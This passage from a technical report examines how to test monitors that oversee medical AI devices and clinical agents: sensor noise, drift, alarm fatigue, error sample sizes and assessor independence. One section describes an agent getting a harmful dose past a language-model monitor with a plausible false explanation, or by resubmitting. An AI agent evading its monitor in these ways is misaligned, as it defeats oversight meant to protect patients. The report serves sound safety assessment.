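With a fixed cut-off, a small sensor error can change how a monitor behaves. For example, the shield designed by Kwon and colleagues stops checking its forecasts when glucose falls below 80 mg/dL. If a patient's glucose is 80 and the sensor alternates between 79 and 81, the check turns off and on every few minutes. Developers could require several readings in a row before the monitor changes mode, but it would then respond more slowly to a real change.

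The simulated studies of insulin monitors described earlier gave the monitor correct readings, so their low miss rates do not include failures caused by incorrect ones. An assessor would need to repeat the runs with realistic sensor errors in the monitor's input and count how often its verdict changed. Training the monitor on readings with such errors may make its verdicts more stable, but only against the kinds of error its developers included.

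### Language models that accept a plausible story

A language-model monitor can accept a false argument because it is well written and medically plausible. Suppose a patient's potassium is 5.6 mmol/L, and the heart-failure agent proposes more spironolactone, which could raise it further. The agent claims that the sample was probably damaged. Blood cells that burst in the tube do release potassium and can falsely raise the result, but nothing in this patient's record suggests that this happened. A monitor that reads the agent's explanation may approve a dose that it would have blocked based on the blood result alone.

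Developers can give the monitor only the agent's proposal and the patient's data, without the agent's explanation. This removes the persuasive text, but it also removes true explanations, so false alarms may increase. Developers could instead use a checker like the Stanford system for clinical text, which should label the damaged sample as not addressed in the record, but someone still has to decide whether the dose is safe.

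A monitor can also apply outdated medical guidance. Until 2020, the FDA had approved SGLT2 inhibitors only for people with diabetes, but they are now one of the four drug classes used for heart failure. A monitor that relied on older texts might block a correct prescription for a heart failure patient without diabetes. Giving the monitor the current guideline with each case should help, as long as someone keeps the guideline up to date. The monitor may still rely on its training where the guideline is ambiguous or doesn't cover the case.

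Finally, the same monitor can give different verdicts on the same case, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. This can turn a fairly good monitor into a poor one if the agent can try again. The table shows three invented proposals, assuming independent runs. In a single run, the monitor passes the first harmful proposal 20% of the time and the second, more deceptive one 70% of the time. It flags the correct proposal 5% of the time.

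| Use of the monitor | First harmful proposal passes | Second harmful proposal passes | Correct proposal stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 70% | 5% |
| Majority of three runs | 10% | 78% | 0.7% |
| Three runs, and any flag blocks | 0.8% | 34% | 14% |
| Agent may submit up to three times | 49% | 97% | 0.01% |

A majority vote makes the verdict more stable but not necessarily more accurate. It helps catch the first harmful proposal but makes the second more likely to pass, because the monitor is usually wrong about the second. Blocking a proposal after any single flag catches more of both but nearly triples the false alarms. To prevent repeated attempts, the device can store the first verdict and apply it to every resubmission, but a small change in wording may make an old proposal look new. Lowering the randomness makes verdicts more repeatable, but the second proposal could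 then pass every time.

### Going out of date

A monitor's sensitivity is an average over the kinds of error that the device makes. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each kind among all errors, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares that the monitor catches within each kind, then

monitor sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

An update to the device can change the shares w and leave the monitor untouched. Suppose the heart-failure agent makes 300 errors in 10,000 proposals. Of these, 200 are obvious, such as a tenfold overdose, and 100 are subtle, such as a normal dose for a patient whose kidneys are getting worse. An update then removes nine out of ten obvious errors:

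| In 10,000 proposals | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors, of which the monitor catches 95% | 200 | 20 |
| Subtle errors, of which the monitor catches 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 240 of 300 | 69 of 120 |
| Monitor sensitivity | 80% | 58% |
| Missed errors | 60 | 51 |
| False alarms, at 5% of correct outputs | 485 | 494 |
| Flags that point to a real error | 33% | 12% |

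After the update, the agent makes 60% fewer errors, but only 15% fewer get past the monitor and reach patients, because the update mostly removed errors that the monitor was already catching. A manufacturer that multiplied the new error rate by the old miss rate would expect 24 missed errors, less than half the real number.

The same thing can happen when a foundation model's developer replaces it with a new version. The errors change if the agent runs on that model, and the values of s change if the monitor does, in which case the monitor's old test results no longer apply.

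A change of patients can have a similar effect even without an update. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of change. *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs. For example, a heart failure clinic might start to treat older patients. *Label shift* is a change in how often an outcome occurs, as might happen if a heatwave made dehydration more common. *Concept drift* is a change in the link between inputs and correct answers, such as when a new guideline changes which dose is right for the same patient. Concept drift is especially hard for an input monitor to detect, because the patients' data look the same as before.

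In the chest X-ray study, one network found 42% of the cases of edema, or fluid in the lungs, at NIH, but only about 1 of 121 at Stanford with the same threshold. The network still ranked the Stanford X-rays well, but most of their scores fell below the threshold. For other findings it became more sensitive, so each hospital had its own mix of errors.

At NIH, heatmaps that concentrated strongly on the chest were slightly more often linked to errors, so a monitor combining several learned signals came to treat them as a warning. In Hanoi, such heatmaps were more often linked to correct answers, so the monitor applied the signal in the wrong direction and did worse than it would have using confidence alone.

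Retraining on errors from the new hospital was a partial remedy. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the combined monitors with local labels, the heatmap measure improved detection of missed findings by 3 to 5 percentage points of AUROC at Stanford, and by about 2 points for one of the networks in Hanoi. The measure did not improve detection of false findings at any hospital. Local retraining also needs adjudicated cases, which a hospital normally lacks when it installs a device, and must be repeated after the next change.

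### Can a drift monitor warn of this?

A hospital could add a drift monitor to find out when its evidence has gone out of date. Such a monitor can detect many changes. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* compared three statistical tests on retinal images with simulated changes in image quality and in patients' sex, ethnicity and other illnesses. The best test trains a classifier to tell new images from old ones, and if the classifier succeeds, the images have changed.

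A detected change may be harmless, though. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two networks that read chest X-rays. Each network summarises an image as 1,024 numbers, and its last layer scores each diagnosis with a weighted sum of those numbers. Some changes to the numbers cancel out in the sum. For example, if a score is 2a − b, adding 1 to a and 2 to b leaves it the same.

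Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind, which left every output the same apart from rounding. A drift monitor that tracked the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six, and one that tracked the outputs raised none. The first monitor's alarms were correct in that the data had changed, but no patient would have received a different result.

The opposite failure also occurred in a follow-up, when Badea and colleagues directly shifted the outputs of two other networks. The monitor of internal numbers missed all six shifts, while the output monitor detected the four larger shifts, which had made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

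They also tested 30 simulated changes to the images, such as blur, rotation and different brightness. The monitor of internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%. No signal was best for every kind of harm. Changes in the average predicted probability best predicted the loss of accuracy in the probabilities themselves, but they predicted the loss of correct yes-or-no answers worse than a simple average from other kinds of change did.

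The changes were artificial, and the first two networks were less accurate than Badea and colleagues had required in their plan. The two networks in the follow-up met a similar standard and also gave alarms for harmless changes, so low accuracy does not explain those alarms. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to measure the monitor's sensitivity again, but a lack of alarms does not show that the earlier measurement still holds.

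Dolin and colleagues propose to follow a drift alarm with a second test. It asks whether performance has dropped by more than an agreed amount τ:

old performance − new performance > τ

They intend the test for the device's performance, but a hospital could also use it to measure the monitor's sensitivity, both overall and within groups of patients. The main obstacle is again the shortage of correct answers. Few manufacturers seem prepared for the task. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

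### Changing how clinicians work

A monitor that works well in tests can still make care less safe by changing what clinicians do. In the table of the agent's update, the share of flags that point to a real error fell from 33% to 12%. If the clinic's staff got used to dismissing flags and rejected only half of the flagged errors, the monitor would stop 29% of the agent's errors instead of 58%. This is *alarm fatigue*, and it becomes more likely as devices improve, because fewer real errors remain among the false alarms.

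The clinic could sort flags by possible harm instead of setting a stricter threshold, which would miss more errors. A suspected overdose would interrupt the clinician, while a doubtful appointment date would go on a list for later. Sorting requires a second judgement about severity, which can also be wrong. Fang and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds to each clinical setting and to how common the disease is there, so a hospital can't simply copy another's settings.

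Clinicians may also check less carefully when the monitor is silent. Let s be the monitor's sensitivity and c the share of the device's errors that clinicians catch without a monitor. With a monitor, they catch a share h of the flagged errors and a share u of the unflagged ones. The monitor improves the total only if

s × h + (1 − s) × u > c

Suppose radiologists catch 90% of a bleed detector's errors on their own. They then get a monitor that flags 77% of the errors, as the Stanford monitor did at its most sensitive setting, and they catch 95% of the errors it flags. They must still catch at least 73% of the errors it doesn't flag to avoid missing more errors than before. If they stop checking unflagged scans altogether, the share of errors that gets through will rise from 10% to 27%.

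There is reason to expect clinicians to pay somewhat less attention when a monitor reassures them. Fang and colleagues say clinicians are more likely to use an AI result when the system tells them clearly how confident it is, and present this as a benefit. It is a benefit when the confidence is justified, but the Stanford monitor also gave its most reassuring message on many missed bleeds.

Evidence about devices without monitors supports the same conclusion. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which wrong AI predictions misled even experts. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations shown to clinicians did not offset the harm from a biased model. Extra information beside an AI result does not reliably make people more critical of it, so a hospital should not assume that a monitor's messages will.

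One remedy is to have clinicians record their own reading before they see the device's or the monitor's output. This keeps their judgement independent but loses much of the time the device was meant to save. Another is to plant known errors among the unflagged cases and measure how many the clinicians catch, as airports do when they insert images of fictitious weapons to keep baggage screeners alert. The hospital then has to make sure no planted error affects a patient's treatment. Neither remedy helps if the heart-failure agent acts without a clinician whenever the monitor raises no flag. Nobody then reviews the unflagged cases, so u is zero, and only later checks, such as the patient's next blood test, can reveal a missed error.

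## What tests show that a monitor works, and how many cases do they need?

A monitor can score well on a test without catching any errors. If 3% of the heart-failure agent's proposals are wrong, a monitor that approves every proposal is 97% accurate.

Now take a monitor that flags 95% of the wrong proposals and passes 95% of the correct ones. The first figure is its sensitivity and the second is its *specificity*. In 10,000 proposals, the results are:

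| | Agent wrong | Agent right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 285 | 485 | 770 |
| Monitor passes | 15 | 9,215 | 9,230 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

This monitor is 95% accurate, two percentage points lower than the monitor that approves everything. Accuracy counts a missed overdose and a needless flag as equal mistakes, and there are many more chances to make the second mistake because correct proposals far outnumber wrong ones.

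Only 285 of the 770 flags, or 37%, were correct. This share depends on how often the agent errs as well as on the monitor. If the agent erred in only 1% of its proposals, 16% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. Ghafouri (2026) made a similar calculation in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* for language models that review clinical agents. For the best of six models, 25% of warnings would be correct if 1% of the agent's runs contained an error, and 63% would be correct if 5% did. An assessor should therefore report the device's error rate along with the monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

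### Measuring harm and lost availability

Overall sensitivity treats all errors alike. Suppose 30 of the agent's 300 errors are serious, and each does 20 times as much harm as a minor one:

| Errors | Number | Caught | Sensitivity | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 270 | 265 | 98% | 265 of 270 units |
| Serious | 30 | 20 | 67% | 400 of 600 units |
| All | 300 | 285 | 95% | 665 of 870 units (76%) |

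The monitor still catches 95% of the errors but misses a third of the serious ones, so an assessor should report sensitivity for each level of severity. Someone also has to choose the weight of 20, preferably before the test, because a developer who knew the results could pick a weight that makes the monitor look better.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that take harm into account. They give each outcome one score for safety (S) and another for how well the system does its job (M). They then compare the average scores of the device alone, the device with its monitor, and an imaginary device that makes no errors:

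- *Safety gain* = S(device with monitor) − S(device alone)
- *Residual hazard* = S(perfect device) − S(device with monitor)
- *Availability cost* = M(device alone) − M(device with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the device without a monitor. If false alarms do no harm, the safety gain in the example is 665 units of harm per 10,000 proposals and the residual hazard is 205. But a patient may get worse while a correct dose increase waits for a clinician. If each false alarm does a fifth as much harm as a minor error, the 485 false alarms do 97 units of harm, which lowers the safety gain to 568 and raises the residual hazard to 302. The availability cost is the delay to 485 useful proposals, about 5% of the total.

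A monitor can appear much more effective when tested on single outputs than when tested in the whole system. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out in front of a self-driving car while smoke, glare or other disturbances affected the camera image. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly. It removed about three quarters of the hazard, with a 6.5% loss of availability, when measured by the detector's errors in each image. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time because a single alarm ended the journey.

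In a second experiment, on emergency landings by drones, the monitor removed 81% of the hazard when Guerin and colleagues counted the bad landing sites it rejected. It removed only 34% when they judged the site where the drone finally landed, because rejecting a good site sometimes left only worse ones. Similarly, in heart failure, rejecting a good new prescription can leave the patient on an old one that is inadequate.

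The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes system-level tests that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor. Developers can do this with virtual patients, but a hospital cannot repeat a patient's treatment under the same conditions. It has to compare similar groups of patients treated with and without the monitor, ideally in a randomised trial.

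### How many errors a test needs

Only cases where the device was wrong provide evidence about a monitor's sensitivity. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about programs that scan AI agents' records for violations, and adds that a good test set is expensive to build when violations are rare.

Suppose a monitor catches each error with probability s, independently of the others. The probability that it catches all n errors in a test is sⁿ. To show a sensitivity above 95% with 95% confidence, an assessor needs a test that a monitor with s = 0.95 would pass at most 5% of the time:

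0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

The test therefore needs 59 errors, and the monitor has to catch them all. Nobody knows beforehand which outputs are wrong, so at an error rate of 3%, reviewers have to adjudicate about 59 / 0.03 = 1,970 cases to find that many.

| Sensitivity to show | Device errors, with none missed | Cases at a 3% error rate | Cases at a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
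| 90% | 29 | 970 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 1,970 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 9,970 | 299,000 |

These are average numbers of cases. By chance, 1,970 cases may contain fewer than 59 errors, and an assessor would need about 2,400 to be 95% sure of getting 59. Serious errors occur in only 0.3% of cases in the severity example, so showing 95% sensitivity to them takes about 19,700 cases. False alarms are much easier to measure, because 1,970 cases contain about 1,910 correct outputs, which is enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about one percentage point.

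The zero-miss test often fails good monitors. One that really catches 99% of errors has only a 55% chance of catching all 59. An assessor can allow up to k misses, but then needs more errors. The required number comes from the binomial formula, which adds up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k misses:

Σ C(n, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, for i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i errors out of n.

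| Misses allowed | Device errors needed | Cases at a 3% error rate | Chance that a monitor with 99% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,970 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 3,100 | 76% |
| 3 | 153 | 5,100 | 93% |

A monitor also needs to catch more than 95% of the errors in a test to support a claim of 95% sensitivity. If it catches 285 of 300, its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the result only supports a claim of about 92%.

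Many studies calculate such margins with the normal approximation, which works badly for small numbers of rare events. If the monitor misses nothing, the approximation gives a margin of zero, even if the test included only ten errors. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on audits of AI benchmarks, calculated that the approximation's 95% interval would contain the true value only 91% of the time in an audit of 50 items from a set of 1,000 with few positive results. With 500 items, it would do so 95% of the time.

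The binomial formula assumes that the errors are independent. The heart-failure agent may make the same mistake for a patient every week, and a monitor that misses it once will probably miss it again. So 59 errors from 12 patients could provide little more evidence than 12 independent errors. A simple remedy is to count only one randomly chosen error per patient.

The assessor also has to fix the size of the test in advance. If a developer can keep repeating the test with 59 new errors each time, a monitor with a sensitivity of exactly 95% has a 9.5% chance of passing at least one of two tests, and a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same arithmetic for software that detects AI-written text, notes that an audit whose length depends on its results needs sequential methods.

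### Inserted faults and synthetic patients

Developers can quickly create errors for testing by inserting faults into correct outputs. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs in which an agent looked up records and proposed orders in a simulated hospital system. Changing one thing at a time produced 416 faulty runs of eight kinds. Six language models judged the faulty runs and the originals separately.

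The comparison with the originals matters because a judge that flags every run catches every fault. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. With the full run, including the hospital system's responses, they flagged 6% of the correct runs and caught 84% of the faults on average.

Their sensitivity varied with the kind of fault. They caught 98% of actions on the wrong patient and 93% of tenfold dose errors, but only 49% of clinical values that the agent had misreported. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and nine of them mentioned a value that contradicted the record, even though the judge had passed the run.

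The overall figure of 84% therefore depends on how many faults of each kind Ghafouri inserted. The judges caught 80% of the false claims to have placed an order. If such claims made up half of an agent's natural errors and misreported values made up the other half, the same judges would catch only about 65% of the errors.

The test also contained only 12 faults in the most severe class, and five of the six judges caught them all. Ghafouri reports a margin of error of zero for these judges' miss rate, but with 12 cases the binomial formula allows a miss rate of up to 22%. The sixth judge, a model adapted for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses.

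Combining a majority vote of the judges with a rule-based checker raised the share of faults caught to 97%. However, Ghafouri designed both the faults and the checker, and chose the correct originals only from runs that the checker had passed, so the experiment couldn't reveal any false alarms by the checker.

Inserted faults may also be easier to detect than natural errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert 13 kinds of error into medical answers. Another language model then checked whether the intended error was present, and the researchers discarded answers that failed this check twice. The check keeps failed insertions out of the test, but it may also remove subtle errors that a language-model monitor would miss.

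Developers can also simulate whole patients, as in the insulin studies, to obtain hazardous cases that would be unethical to produce in people. But a simulator can produce only the errors its equations allow, so a monitor that does well on virtual patients may still fail when a real patient does something the equations omit, such as running after lunch.

In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend testing monitors with synthetic inputs before release. For example, a developer could alter some images and check whether the monitor recognises them as unfamiliar. This takes little effort because the developer knows which images are altered, but a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images may still miss errors. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also acknowledge that reproducing the full variety of real inputs is as hard as training a network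 that generalises perfectly.

### Enriched case sets and shadow mode

An assessor who wants natural errors can sample more cases from patient groups in which the device often fails. In the earlier kidney example, the agent erred in 15% of patients with advanced kidney disease and in 2.5% of the others. A random sample of 800 cases would contain about 24 errors, while a sample of 400 patients with that disease and 400 others would contain about 70.

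However, the enriched sample gives a misleading overall miss rate. The monitor missed 80% of the errors in kidney patients and 5% in the others, so it would miss about 69% of the errors in this sample, compared with 20% in normal use. The assessor can correct for this by counting each of the other patients 24 times, because the sample includes only 400 of 9,600. But this makes the estimate more sensitive to chance, because each missed error among those 400 would count as 24.

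No such correction is possible if the errors come from incident reports, because nobody knows what share of all errors gets reported. Someone noticed each reported error, so these errors may also be easier for a monitor to detect than ones that went unnoticed.

Shadow mode gives the most direct evidence about natural errors. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI system in Britain's National Health Service that first ran in shadow mode and whose output was reviewed afterwards. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that shadow-mode data reflect the real mix of patients, equipment and working conditions, which older data may not.

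In shadow mode, reviewers have to wait for the agent to make errors at its usual rate. At a clinic where the agent makes 50 proposals a day, they would find 59 errors in about 40 days if the error rate were 3%. At 0.1%, they would need more than three years, by which time the developer would probably have updated the agent.

Hiding the output also limits what the clinic can learn. Patients receive the doses their clinicians choose, so the clinic cannot see how the agent responds to the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. It also cannot find out whether clinicians would act on the monitor's flags. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for studying how a model behaves in new conditions, but treats them as a step towards prospective trials that measure the effect on patients.

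### The blind spot after release

Once a monitor is in use, clinicians normally review only the cases it flags. In the example, they would check 770 proposals and confirm 285 errors. The 15 missed errors would remain among the 9,230 unflagged proposals, and the clinic would have no record of them. If confirmed errors later fell to 150, the clinic could not tell whether the agent had improved or the monitor had got worse.

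More analysis of the flagged cases cannot solve this problem, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. They study systems that select documents for people to read, for example in a lawsuit, but their argument also applies to monitors. Two clinics could have identical results for flagged cases even if every unflagged proposal were correct at one and wrong at the other. Both would have the same evidence, because nobody has reviewed the unflagged proposals. Without further assumptions, any valid upper limit on missed errors must therefore allow for all 9,230 unflagged proposals being wrong.

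The clinic has to adjudicate a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose reviewers check 500 and find no errors. If a share q of all unflagged cases were wrong, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this probability to 5% gives the upper limit:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.597%

The monitor could have missed about 55 errors, or 0.6% of the 9,230 unflagged proposals. It caught 285, so its sensitivity could be as low as 285 / (285 + 55) = 84%. The clinic could truthfully report that at least 99.4% of unflagged proposals were correct, but this mostly reflects the agent's own accuracy.

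| Unflagged cases checked | Errors found | Upper limit on missed errors | Sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 55 | 84% |
| 500 | 1 | 87 | 77% |
| 3,000 | 5 | 32 | 90% |

The limits are slightly cautious because the formula ignores the fixed size of the pool. An exact calculation for 9,230 cases lowers the 55 to 53. The clinic should expect a result close to the last row, since a sample of 3,000 would contain about five of the 15 missed errors among the 9,230 cases. Even after 3,000 adjudications, the clinic could claim a sensitivity of only about 90% for a monitor whose true sensitivity is 95%. Finding no missed errors, as in the first row, would be partly luck, since a sample of 500 has a 43% chance of containing none of the 15.

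Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out m missed errors among N unflagged cases takes a number of checks roughly proportional to N/m, even if reviewers use earlier results to choose each case. Checking more kidney patients may find errors sooner, but a claim about the other patients still requires a random sample of them.

### Testing for decline and after updates

Monitors can get worse as patients, devices and medical practice change, so the clinic has to repeat its checks. Dolin and colleagues propose two statistical tests with fixed false-alarm rates. One compares current performance with past performance, and the other checks whether performance has fallen below a required minimum. Both start by assuming that performance is acceptable and raise an alarm only if the data contradict this.

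With this approach, too little data can look like good performance. Suppose the required sensitivity is 95% and reviewers find 30 device errors each quarter. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, the test can raise an alarm only when the monitor has missed at least five of them. If the monitor's sensitivity has fallen to 85%, the test will raise an alarm in only 48% of quarters. The lack of an alarm is therefore no reason to keep trusting the monitor. The 59-error test instead requires evidence that the monitor is sensitive enough, so a monitor can't pass when there are too few errors to test it on.

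Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms across many tests, which a hospital would need if it tested several groups of patients. They also propose a test for changes in where errors occur, because performance can decline for one group while the average stays the same.

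To reduce the cost of adjudication, Dolin and colleagues suggest substitutes for the correct answer, such as billing codes or laboratory results. For the heart-failure agent, a high potassium result a week after a dose increase could indicate an error, but potassium can rise for other reasons. They also warn that such substitutes may become less reliable over time. Their proposal is limited to predictive models, so it does not directly cover a supervisory agent built on a language model.

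An update to either the agent or the monitor requires a new test. In the earlier example, an update to the agent lowered the sensitivity of an unchanged monitor from 80% to 58%. Guerin and colleagues likewise regard a monitor's results as valid only for the device and setting tested.

Reusing the old test cases can make a changed monitor look better than it is. If a developer retrains the monitor on the 15 errors it missed and repeats the test, the monitor may catch all 300 errors without having improved on new cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require new cases after any redesign that uses the test results. Even a developer who learns only that the monitor failed gains some information about the test set.

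A developer can compare several versions of a monitor on one test set by listing them in advance and holding each to a stricter test. With ten candidate thresholds, the 5% allowed chance of wrongly passing a monitor is split evenly, leaving 0.5% for each. Each version then has to catch 104 errors without a miss, instead of 59.

When only the agent has changed, the assessor can run the new version on recorded cases and adjudicate only the outputs that changed, as long as the developer did not use those cases to improve the agent. But a more accurate agent makes the monitor harder to test. If the update lowers the error rate from 3% to 1%, collecting 59 errors takes 5,900 cases instead of 1,970.

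### Who decides when experts disagree?

All these calculations assume that reviewers can tell which outputs were wrong. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, judged whether inserted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers judged each of 117 pairs of original and altered answers and agreed on 81 (69%).

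This agreement is barely better than chance. The reviewers answered yes about 80% of the time, and two people who answered yes at random that often would agree on 68% of the pairs. κ would be about 0.03, although it is unreliable when most answers are the same. Reviewers may agree more about whether a dose is wrong than about how much the error matters. In the Stanford study of clinical text, clinicians who checked simple claims against the record agreed 88.5% of the time. Low agreement on clinical importance is still a problem for any measure that weights errors by severity.

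Even rare mistakes by reviewers can distort the result. If they wrongly mark 1% of the agent's 9,700 correct proposals as errors, they add 97 false errors, of which the monitor flags about five. Its measured sensitivity then falls from 95% to 73%, although the monitor has not changed. Reviewers can also overlook real errors. If they recognise only 80%, the clean audit of 500 cases is consistent with up to about 69 missed errors instead of 55, and the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 81%.

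At least two qualified people should therefore judge each case independently, without knowing whether the monitor flagged it. A flag might persuade them that something is wrong, which would make the monitor look better than it is. For the heart-failure agent, the judges could be cardiologists or specialist pharmacists with no stake in the product, and a third specialist could settle disagreements. A language model with a scoring checklist would be cheaper, but Farrow and colleagues found that inserting errors often didn't change such scores.

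Some disagreements about doses have no single right answer. Before seeing the agent's proposal, two reviewers can each write down the range of doses they would accept. A proposed dose outside both ranges is a clear error, and a dose outside only one is a disputed case.

How disputed cases are counted can decide whether a monitor passes. Suppose both reviewers agree that 240 proposals are clear errors, and the monitor flags 235 of them. They disagree about another 120, of which it flags 50. Its sensitivity is 98% if only the clear errors count and 79% if the disputed cases also count as errors. If the required sensitivity is 95%, the monitor passes only under the first rule, so the assessor has to choose the rule before anyone sees the results.

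## Who assesses the monitor, and what do regulators require?

Before a test begins, someone has to set the required sensitivity, the number of errors and the rule for disputed cases. Any of these choices can decide whether the monitor passes, and a company with a launch date has a reason to prefer lenient ones. The choice of assessor can therefore change the result even if everyone is honest.

### Three kinds of independence

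IEEE 1012, a verification and validation standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, divides an assessor's independence into three kinds:

- *Technical independence* means that the assessors did not help to build the system and form their own understanding of the problem it has to solve.
- *Managerial independence* means that they work for a separate organisation, choose what to test and how, and can report their findings without the developer's permission.
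- *Financial independence* means that the developer does not control their budget, so it cannot end an inconvenient test by cutting off the money.

An assessor can have one kind of independence without the others. Suppose the manufacturer of the heart-failure agent pays ten laboratories to run the 59-error test, each on new cases, and keeps the right to withhold any report. The laboratories do honest work and are technically independent, because they had no part in the monitor's design. But, as in the earlier calculation, even an inadequate monitor can have a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests, and the manufacturer can publish only that result. Registering each test publicly before it starts would reveal that the other nine were run.

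Technical independence also takes more work with a learned monitor than with ordinary software. An outside team that reuses the developer's test cases inherits the developer's labels, including any errors where the original radiologists missed a bleed. The team needs its own list of hazards and its own reviewers to adjudicate at least some of the cases.

Under IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, how independent the assessor must be depends on the system. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and higher levels require greater reliability.

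| Level | Minimum assessor | Minimum if the design is novel or complex |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

Medical manufacturers generally follow other standards, but the last column is still useful because learned monitors are both novel and complex. Copying the whole table would be a mistake, though. SIL 1 covers safety functions that fail on 1% to 10% of the rare occasions when they have to act, so a monitor that misses 5% of errors would need only one independent colleague to assess it, even if a missed error can kill. For other stages of a project, such as hazard analysis, IEC 61508 bases the required independence on the possible harm, which suits monitors better.

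### Who could do the assessment?

Five kinds of organisation could assess a monitor. One is a *notified body*, which an EU country has designated to check products before they go on sale.

| Assessor | Access | Remaining conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate team at the manufacturer | Everything, including abandoned designs | Its employer profits if the monitor passes |
| EU notified body | The technical documentation, and further evidence on request | The manufacturer chooses it and pays its fees |
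| Contracted laboratory | Whatever the contract grants | It wants more work from whoever pays |
| Hospital | Its own patients' records and outcomes, but rarely the training data | It has paid for the device and may depend on the time it saves |
| Regulator | Whatever it can demand from an applicant | Industry fees fund part of FDA's device reviews, and politicians may want faster approvals |

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that organisations of health care providers are lobbying FDA to give technology companies the main responsibility for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. The makers do have the best access, but a manufacturer can be responsible for a monitor's safety without being the only one who tests it, just as a company is responsible for its accounts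 while an outside auditor examines them.

A contracted laboratory has fewer conflicts if the client is not the developer, as in ADVOCATE, where ARPA-H hired Johns Hopkins. The laboratory still depends on the developer for three kinds of access:

- *Training-data lineage* is a record of where each dataset and its labels came from, and which models learned from them. With this record, an assessor can find out that the device and the monitor both learned from the same hospital's scans, and then test for a shared blind spot.
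- *Error logs* should include the cases that the monitor passed as well as those it flagged. Each entry also needs the version numbers of the device and the monitor, or the assessor may mix results from before and after an update.
- *A test interface* lets the assessor run new cases through a fixed version of both models. The developer should not be able to keep these cases and train on them.

An assessor with only the test interface can measure how many errors the monitor misses but may not find out why. One with only the documents can find suspicious overlaps but cannot tell how much they matter. Hospitals can follow what happened to patients but usually know little about how either model was made. A workable arrangement would have the manufacturer's team do most of the testing, a laboratory repeat part of it on secret cases, and the hospital measure the results in its own patients.

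### The argument an assessor would examine

Test results alone don't establish that a monitor is safe enough, because someone also has to justify the required sensitivity and the choice of cases. Safety engineers set out this reasoning in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a published method for building one around a learned component. It has six stages, and for the heart-failure monitor they might produce these claims:

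| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The monitor's task follows from the hazards of the agent | List of hazards, and a description of what happens after each flag |
| Requirements | Catching 95% of serious errors makes the remaining risk acceptable | Calculation of the harm from missed errors and delayed treatment |
| Data | The data represent the patients whom the agent will treat | Data lineage, number of cases in each patient group, checks of the labels |
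| Training | The developer had good reasons for its choice of model and threshold | Record of the alternatives it tried |
| Verification | The monitor meets its requirements on cases that its developers have not seen | At least 59 serious errors with none missed, in a test by separate staff |
| Deployment | The monitor works as well in the clinic as it did in the test | Shadow-mode results, and a log of errors found in use |

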